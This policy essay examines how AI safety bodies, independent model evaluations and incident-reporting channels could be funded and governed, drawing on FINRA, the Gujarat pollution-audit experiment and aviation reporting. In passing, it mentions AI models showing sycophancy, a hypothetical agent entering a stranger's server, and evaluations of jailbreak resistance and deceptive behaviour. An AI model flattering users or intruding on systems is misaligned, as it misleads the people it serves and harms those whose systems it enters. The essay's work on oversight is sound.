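Suppose a coordinating body needs $30 million a year and has six members, two with annual revenues of $60 billion each and the others with $20 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. These figures are invented. The body could charge every member the same amount, charge in proportion to revenue, or charge each member a base fee of $1 million and split the remaining $24 million in proportion to revenue.

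| Member's revenue ($ billion) | Equal shares ($ million) | By revenue ($ million) | Floor plus revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 12 | 10.6 |
| 60 | 5 | 12 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.32 |

Equal shares are simple, but they cost the smallest member 0.25% of its revenue and the largest members less than 0.01%. Charging by revenue costs every member 0.02%. With the floor, the smallest member pays about 0.07% of its revenue and the largest pay slightly under 0.02%.

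The differences are greater for a newcomer. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that joined as the seventh member would pay $4.3 million under equal shares, or 4.3% of its revenue, which it might need for its own safety team. It would pay about $20,000 under the revenue formula and just over $1 million with the floor.

The existing members, however, might be more willing to admit the start-up under equal shares, because its arrival would cut each of their bills by about $700,000. Under the revenue formula, they would save almost nothing and would have to serve another company, which could also leak their secrets. A minimum fee that matched the cost of serving one more member would remove the financial objection, but $1 million is too much for most start-ups. A minimum of $50,000 might be a better compromise.

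Revenue is also an awkward basis for a fee. Google, Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money from businesses other than AI, so a formula based on total revenue would charge them for advertising, shopping and office software. A formula based on AI revenue would be fairer, but companies would have to agree on which sales counted, and their fees could reveal sales figures they want to keep from competitors. A rival who knew that a company had paid $12 million at a rate of 0.02% could work out that its AI revenue was $60 billion. The body could have an outside accountant calculate the fees, or set them by broad revenue bands, so that each fee revealed much less.

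Even an accurate revenue figure would only roughly indicate how much a member benefits. A young company with few sales might run thousands of agents and learn a great deal from every warning, while a much larger one might use AI mainly to sort photographs.

### Votes and departures

If votes were proportional to fees under the revenue formula, the two largest companies would hold 80% of the votes and could decide everything. If each member had one vote, the other four could outvote them while paying only 20% of the budget. A body could avoid both problems by requiring important decisions to win support from a majority of members and from members who together pay a majority of the fees. It could also give seats to independent directors, who would not have a company's finances to protect when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing finding.

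A large payer can still exert pressure without winning a vote, because it can leave. The next table shows what would happen if one of the two $60 billion companies left and the body tried to keep its $30 million budget.

| Formula | Income lost | New fee for the other $60 billion member | New fee for the $2 billion member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5 million (17%) | $6 million, up from $5 million | $6 million, up from $5 million |
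| By revenue | $12 million (40%) | $20 million, up from $12 million | $0.67 million, up from $0.4 million |
| Floor plus revenue | $10.6 million (35%) | $17.7 million, up from $10.6 million | $1.56 million, up from $1.32 million |

The formula that charges small members the least therefore makes the body most dependent on large ones. The second large company could also leave rather than pay $8 million more, which would bring the total loss under the revenue formula to 80% of the original budget.

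Notice periods and reserves reduce this danger. If members had to give a year's notice and the body had saved another $12 million, the body could keep its staff for two years after a large company decided to leave. The rules should also require a departing company to keep past warnings confidential, since its staff will still know what they have read. The body also has to decide whether to warn a former member about a new danger that could harm outsiders.

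### Paying only if the others pay

Founding members could each promise to pay if enough of the others do. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter likewise take a backer's money only if a project reaches its target.

The earlier example with six equal members shows how this can stop free riding. Each member promises to pay $4.8 million if all the others do, which would fund the best budget of $29 million and leave each member $12.2 million better off. If one refuses, the promises lapse and the budget falls back to the $4 million that members would pay voluntarily. Even if the other five paid all of that, the one that refused would gain only $8 million, so it does better by signing.

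The drawback is that every member has a veto. A developer that expected the shared work to help its rivals more than itself might never sign, and a developer that wanted the work could still hold out for a lower fee. If the contract needed only five signatures, one refusal would not stop it, but the free-rider problem would return. A member that stayed out while the other five paid would gain $16.1 million, compared with $12.2 million if it joined them. If two members stayed out, the contract would fail.

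Some members might also refuse to sign because they expect the others to refuse. A member owes nothing if the contract fails, but signing may still take lawyers' time and a discussion with the board. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying a small bonus to everyone who had signed if the contract failed. With a bonus of $100,000, a developer that expected its rivals to refuse would still have a reason to sign. A foundation could guarantee the bonuses in the six-member example for at most $500,000, and it would pay nothing if the contract succeeded.

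A conditional pledge works best when the body cannot start without the money. In the earlier example with one large member, the other five know that the large member will pay $11 million alone if negotiations fail. Signing makes each of them only $0.8 million better off, so they would wait if the fee were slightly higher. Members have a similar reason to wait if the organisers would start work with half the money.

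Conditional pledges suit fees but not near-miss reports, because members can withhold reports without anyone noticing. A pledge that covers the first year also has to be renewed. By then the office exists, and members may expect the others to keep it open even if they stop paying.

Some people have proposed slowing AI development through conditional promises, in which each developer agrees to pause if its rivals do. Promising to help fund a safety network if rivals also contribute would be much less demanding, because a company would only have to pay a fee, not give up its competitive position. The Frontier Model Forum's published criteria include no such condition, nor do press accounts of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

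### Hassabis's proposal and the regulator it copied

The plan for that body began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, he argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence, which could do everything a human mind can, was probably only a few years away. He called for an American standards body to test the most advanced models. He told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

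The body proposed by Demis Hassabis would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would work with government agencies and national laboratories on national security. Start-ups and academics whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes his plan to make the tests compulsory for models sold in the United States once the tests had proved reliable.

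Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would pay for the proposed body. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis expected the industry's money to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power for large tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*.

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates about 3,000 American brokerage firms. It licenses brokers, writes rules, looks for market manipulation and punishes misconduct. The firms pay for it through an annual charge based on their revenue, a charge for each registered employee, a small charge on share sales, and fees for services such as registration.

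The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file rule changes, including fee changes, with the SEC. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most members of FINRA's board come from outside the industry.

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's fees, FINRA's work much like a tax on the industry. The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a decision cannot stop paying and carry on trading. FINRA also has thousands of payers, so losing any one of them would do it little harm.

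Hassabis's plan won quick support. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Such an agency would need a law and probably public money.

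### From a federal plan to a private one

According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his essay that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Under that plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, the SEC would have supervised the new body. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency that American law explicitly allows to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

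*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became involved.

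Etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July. Altman said that the leading developers would have to create a standards body even without the government's support. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight.

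Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly building an AI safety watchdog, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, set guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and decide how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. It would also set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and their developers.

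The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, but some members think it has too few resources to do so thoroughly.

That decision could affect the Authority's budget more than all its other tasks combined. As an illustration, 20 people at $300,000 each could write standards and approve auditors for $6 million a year, while testing 15 models a year at $2 million each would add $30 million. Press accounts of the September plan include no budget or fee formula and do not identify who would pay. Hassabis proposed that the leading developers pay, and the founders will presumably do so at first. Nobody has reported whether they would pay equally or how a smaller company could join.

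The working group considered several well-known people to run the Authority but had not approached all of them. The possible chief executives were Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice was on a shortlist for chair. Some of the companies' representatives still hope to revive the partnership with the government, and a well-connected leader might help.

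Its launch was still unconfirmed in early December. The three companies had also signed a separate set of rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Meta, Nvidia and xAI on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

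On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. If the Authority opens in 2027, the signatories may already have chosen their auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifies an auditor.

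### What the Authority would lack

The reported plan copies FINRA's name and many of its tasks, but it leaves out most of the legal powers behind them.

| | FINRA | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Almost every broker that deals with the public | Nobody, and the rules for joining are undecided |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | No government agency |
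| Who pays | All member firms, under rules filed with the SEC | Not reported |
| What it can do to a firm that breaks the rules | Fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | Not reported |
| Where a firm can appeal | The SEC, then a federal court | Not reported |

Voluntary membership would affect both the Authority's budget and its standards. If three founders each paid a third of the costs and one left after a bad test result, the other two would each have to pay 50% more to keep the work going. They would know this when deciding how strict to make the standards. The departing company could keep selling its models, although customers and insurers might ask why it had left.

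The Authority would also have some influence over non-member companies, because its benchmarks would determine which models needed an evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be part of the first round, but could come under the standards if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will make it harder for competitors to enter the market. A $2 million test would hardly affect a company with $60 billion in revenue, but it could keep a small open-source developer from releasing a model. Large companies could therefore benefit from strict standards as well as lax ones, depending on who has to meet them.

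### Whether developers should run their own watchdog

The companies have a good argument that an industry-run body would move faster than the government, which has made little progress. The executive order stalled, and Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that avoids people from the leading developers will struggle to find experts who can test the most advanced models. An industry-run body can hire those people, pay them well and update its tests whenever a new model makes the old ones obsolete.

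But FINRA's history gives reason to worry about who benefits from such a body, even under SEC supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. According to Kahn, FINRA did not label any firms as high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

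SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in finding misconduct, and it relied on public information. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he knew FINRA's enforcement from the inside. Neither criticism proves that the fees caused the leniency, since tax-funded regulators can be lenient too. FINRA is also better protected from pressure by the firms that fund it than the Authority would be, because no broker can threaten to take its fee elsewhere.

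The risk is clearest in the Authority's guidelines for reporting incidents, because its founders would help decide which of their own failures they had to report. If they set the threshold at $1 million of damage, they would not have to report an agent that entered a stranger's server and did nothing there. They might choose that figure for a sensible reason, such as avoiding too many trivial reports, but outsiders could not easily tell whether they had chosen it out of self-interest.

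Most of the companies' arguments about speed and expertise support using industry money and knowledge, but they do not show that the companies need to control the decisions. The companies could commit their fees for five years, allow no reductions in response to a test result, and give most of the board's votes to people who work for none of them. Hassabis's original plan partly did this, with independent experts on the board and a federal agency above it. Nobody has reported who would sit on the Authority's board, apart from the names considered for chair.

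The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a clear timetable for making the system compulsory. The companies could arrange the audits themselves, but they would need the government to make membership compulsory. Congress would probably have to give an agency the kind of authority over AI developers that the SEC has over brokers.

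## Paying for evaluations through a common fund

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each developer hires its own outside evaluator. Several payers could instead contribute to a common fund that none of them controlled alone, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. It could also pay for tests that every developer would use but none would build for itself.

### Two problems when developers pay separately

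An evaluator that depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects the contract to last another five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it would cost the evaluator $2 million in profit on average. An evaluator that values its reputation may write the report anyway, but the developer can then hire someone else. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and a "lopsided power dynamic", with no uniform rules to protect them.

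A common fund would end evaluators' dependence on developers for their fees, but it would need separate rules about shares, consulting work and later jobs. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still own shares in them, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. They also cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

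Developers also benefit from tests they did not pay for, so shared tests invite free riding, as other shared work does. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside groups to develop safety tests. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*, the company said the tools would benefit "the whole ecosystem", though it was unclear how Anthropic would share its findings.

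Conflicts of interest and the lack of shared tests are separate problems, and developers could solve either one alone. Each developer could pay for its own evaluation through an intermediary that chose the evaluator, which would reduce the conflict of interest but produce no shared tests. Or several developers could split the cost of a new test but still each hire a friendly evaluator to run it. A fund that tries to solve both problems should keep separate accounts for evaluations and shared tests, because evaluating many new models in one year could otherwise use up the money for shared tests.

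### How the fund would work

Suppose the fund serves six developers that each release two models a year. Twelve evaluations at $2 million each cost $24 million. Repeating three of them in a shorter form costs $3 million, and shared tests and a small office cost another $3 million. The total is $30 million, the same budget used earlier to compare membership fees, and the same formulas could divide it.

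The fund should collect contributions before the year's evaluations begin, so that a developer cannot withhold its money after a bad report. The developer could still refuse to pay the following year, so multi-year commitments would help. Once they have paid, developers are also tempted to request too many evaluations, because each extra one costs them nothing. If one developer submitted six models instead of two, the fund's costs would rise by $8 million. The fund could give each developer a quota and charge the full price for evaluations beyond it.

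An independent board would decide which evaluators qualify, what they must test and how much they earn. If the contributors appoint most of the directors, they can still act together to favour lenient evaluators. Outside directors would be harder to influence, but many people who understand how to test advanced models have worked for a developer or might want to.

The board could assign evaluators by lottery, so that developers could not reward leniency with more work. This requires enough qualified evaluators. If only three can test for biological dangers, a developer allowed to reject two on security grounds could in effect choose the third. The board could therefore limit each developer to one objection a year and ask for its reasons in writing.

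The board should also fix the price before the work starts and pay it regardless of what the evaluator finds. Evaluators then cannot win contracts by offering to do less work for less money. But a price based on an average model would be too low for an unusually complicated agent, and an evaluator might respond by dropping its most expensive tests.

Someone must then check the evaluators. A second team could repeat part of a random sample of evaluations if the developer kept the same version of each model available. Evaluators who expect to check one another's work might be lenient, so the checkers should preferably not compete for the same contracts.

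The fund needs rules on who sees the results. The developer has to see them early to correct factual errors and repair dangerous flaws, but it should not be able to rewrite the conclusions. The other contributors could receive the testing method and a general warning, but they should not learn how well a rival's unreleased model performs, which is competitively sensitive. If the rules withhold too much, the contributors get little for their money and the public cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

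### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tried most of this design on Indian factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. Audit firms already could not serve the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. For most plants, that was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors had probably not made all the measurements they reported.

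The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

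Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, a drop of 23 percentage points. The result held when comparing audits by the same firm, since some firms worked under both systems at once. This is strong evidence that the new terms made auditors more truthful, rather than that the new system happened to attract more honest firms.

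Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut emissions the most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Extra inspections in the same project achieved less. Recently retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution, according to the policy report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

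The researchers introduced the new audit system as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the pool, the higher fee, the re-checks or the accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues found some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy pay helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, plants could bribe auditors despite the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. An auditor assigned by lottery would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them. An AI fund that copied only the pooled payment might therefore achieve much less than the experiment did.

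### From factories to AI models

The experiment's results show how to spend a common fund well. But the researchers raised the money themselves, so they did not test how to persuade rivals to pay in, which may be the hardest part of a common fund for AI.

A regulator could also close the plants or have their water and electricity cut off. A developer that received a bad report from a voluntary fund could release its model anyway. The report might still influence customers and governments, but the developer would have less reason to change its behaviour than the plant owners did.

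Re-checks would also be harder for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, but AI evaluators have not agreed on an equivalent procedure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a result applies much beyond the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test systems of several agents instead of a single model. If one evaluator gets past a model's safeguards in 30% of attempts and another in 45%, the difference may be due only to their prompts.

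Paying evaluators for accuracy could therefore backfire, because they would earn more by running the tests that the checkers were likely to run than by looking for failures that nobody expects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, a fund could check simpler things, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported.

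In the first year of the experiment 42 audit firms took part, but only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, so a lottery would soon send the same people back to the same developer. There may also be less to gain in AI, because Gujarat's audits were largely corrupt and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is good evidence that auditors can become more truthful when the audited company stops choosing and paying them, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in AI.

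### A plan for an AI Assessment Fund

In a plan published on the website Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies finance the common fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Charitable donors could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

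The fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show experience in testing models and good internal security, and they would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

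If six companies each paid between $10 million and $50 million a year, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million annually. At the invented price of $2 million per evaluation used above, this would pay for 30 to 150 evaluations, far more than the twelve in the example. Money probably would not limit such a fund, at least at first, but a shortage of qualified assessors might.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computing power records the cost as an operating expense, so it could owe little while the cloud company that built the data centre owed a lot. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, avoids this problem by defining a developer's AI spending as money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. The fund could use the same definition.

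The plan also does not specify what would happen if a company refused to contribute, and it includes no random re-checks of finished assessments. Rotation is a sensible safeguard, but Gujarat's old system also had a rotation rule, and a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Under the plan, the fund would make that choice, which is probably a more important protection than rotation.

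### The AI Safety Fund

Four rival developers have already paid into a joint fund, although it supports research and does not evaluate their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The published accounts do not break down the fund's $12 million by contributor, so it is unclear whether the developers shared the cost fairly or how much came from the other donors.

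The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000, for work on tests for biological dangers, ways of dealing with other dangerous abilities, and detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models. In November 2025 a second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000, for work on biological and computer security, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds leave at most $2.8 million for running costs and later projects.

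Much of this work is useful to developers that never contributed. One grant produced the virology test mentioned earlier. Another paid the firm Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone misuse bacteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the prompts had not yet been released, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. A fund for shared tests must pay for such reviews as well as the tests.

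In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. The Forum was an obvious replacement because it already knew the contributors and the field. But its operating board consists of executives from its member companies, so the fund lost the independent management that Koivula and Tlaie recommend. Their plan, published a month after the announcement, cites Meridian's role as a precedent.

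The change matters less for research grants than it would for evaluations, because funding a study of bacterial threats does not involve judging a contributor's product. Companies can still influence which questions researchers ask. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated statement by another grant-maker, argued that the fund concentrated on testing for dangerous abilities, which suited the developers' strengths, and that developers neglected areas such as alignment theory. The grant-maker was also promoting its own approach, and a fund set up to produce evaluations could reasonably spend most of its money on them.

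The fund shows that rivals will pool a modest sum for tests that others can use, but it is much weaker evidence that they would pay every year for evaluators they could not choose. The Forum's reference to "remaining funds" suggests that it is spending down a single pot of money rather than collecting regular contributions.

### Evaluations without a fund

Two developers can test each other's models without a common fund, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, both switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found that nearly all the models from both companies showed some degree of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that Claude models followed the order of priority among instructions well but resisted jailbreaks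 less well.

A rival developer has the expertise to find serious flaws and no wish to hide them. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing helps developers notice blind spots in their own work, and that direct relationships allow a closer technical exchange than an intermediary does. But each developer knows that the other can answer a harsh report with one of its own, so both might soften their findings. A small developer with no testing team has little to offer in return. The results of the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic were also soon out of date, because the companies released newer models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, after the tests.

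An evaluator can instead refuse developers' money. METR relies mainly on donations. It does not accept funding from AI companies or donations made by their employees or at their direction, and it takes no payment for assessing developers' risks. It does use substantial free computing credit from the companies. Under this policy, developers cannot pressure METR by threatening to withhold a fee, but they can still refuse it access. Charities also end up paying to examine some of the richest companies in the world, so the developers free ride on METR's donors.

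In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and talk to staff, whereas most external evaluators see only a finished or nearly finished model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for this work, while the non-profits it was discussing trials with would use their own money.

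Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. For Anthropic, that is at least $200 million a year, or at least four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. The comparison is rough because the sum may cover much more than evaluators' fees, but it suggests that a large developer could afford to contribute to a common fund and that agreeing to share control would be harder.

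Anthropic has acknowledged the conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it has a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

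METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a developer and an evaluator can settle many terms without money. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object publicly without revealing them. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

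OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees. Two of them believed this was because of how they had communicated with evaluators, while OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is correct, evaluators with guaranteed pay from a common fund would still learn little if employees were afraid to talk to them.

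### Who pays under audit laws

Lawmakers have mostly kept the arrangement in which developers hire and pay their own auditors. The table shows the rules in Illinois, in California and in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

| | Who must have an audit | Who hires the auditor | Rule on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer pays, but not according to the result |
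| California's frontier AI law | Nobody | – | None |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing verification | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, choosing a licensed organisation | Not stated; regulators must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |

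The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has followed the act and whether its internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, the same freedom that let Gujarat's plants reward leniency.

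The state may also find the results hard to use. No Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit, though the developer must keep a copy (DLA Piper, 2026). In July, DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only one in the United States that required third-party audits of AI. Under California's law, large developers need only describe how they use third parties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*), so they decide whether to hire an evaluator and pay for any they hire.

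LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the federal bill as introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. The bill's system of continuing verification would be the closest of these to the Gujarat design. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the government could see the unredacted version. Officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, similar to a re-check, and could revoke the licence of a verifier that was no longer independent of the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the verifiers' independence.

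The bill would weaken another source of discipline by protecting a licensed verifier from most lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, which a lottery would need. But the bill would not set up a lottery, so a developer unhappy with one verifier could look for a more accommodating one with a licence.

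## Paying for incident channels

The people running a common fund can plan evaluations because developers know roughly when their next models will be ready, but incidents are unpredictable. An incident channel may receive nothing serious for months and then reports of two break-ins in a week, so its budget has to cover staff on standby.

Some of an incident channel's tasks also cost far more than others. Suppose a channel receives 400 reports a year, most of them near misses. Its staff read every report, circulate lessons from 100 and investigate eight in depth. The figures below are invented and assume that an analyst's time costs $150 an hour.

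| Task | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and sorting reports | 400 reports, 3 hours each | $180,000 |
| Anonymising | 100 reports, 4 hours each | $60,000 |
| Circulating lessons | 100 reports, 5 hours each | $75,000 |
| Investigating | 8 incidents, 1,000 hours each | $1,200,000 |
| Keeping reporters' trust | Secure system, legal advice, a yearly outside check | $285,000 |
| Total | | $1,800,000 |

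Investigation takes two-thirds of the money because investigators have to reconstruct what an agent did from its logs, interview the engineers, check what any contractor set up, and rerun the model to see whether the failure recurs. Each incident is different, so little of this work carries over to the next.

Investigation is also the easiest task to cut. Without the eight investigations, the channel would cost $600,000 and could still publish the same totals for reports received and alerts sent. The developer will usually have made some inquiry of its own, so a funder may see little reason to pay for another. The cost of investigations is hard to predict too. If 14 incidents needed investigating instead of eight, the bill would rise by $900,000 in the middle of a financial year.

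Earning reporters' trust costs less money, but it requires concessions from funders. For example, a regulator that pays for a confidential channel must accept that it will not learn who sent each report, even when it would like to punish the sender.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

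The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a national reporting programme. It soon recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the FAA therefore asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

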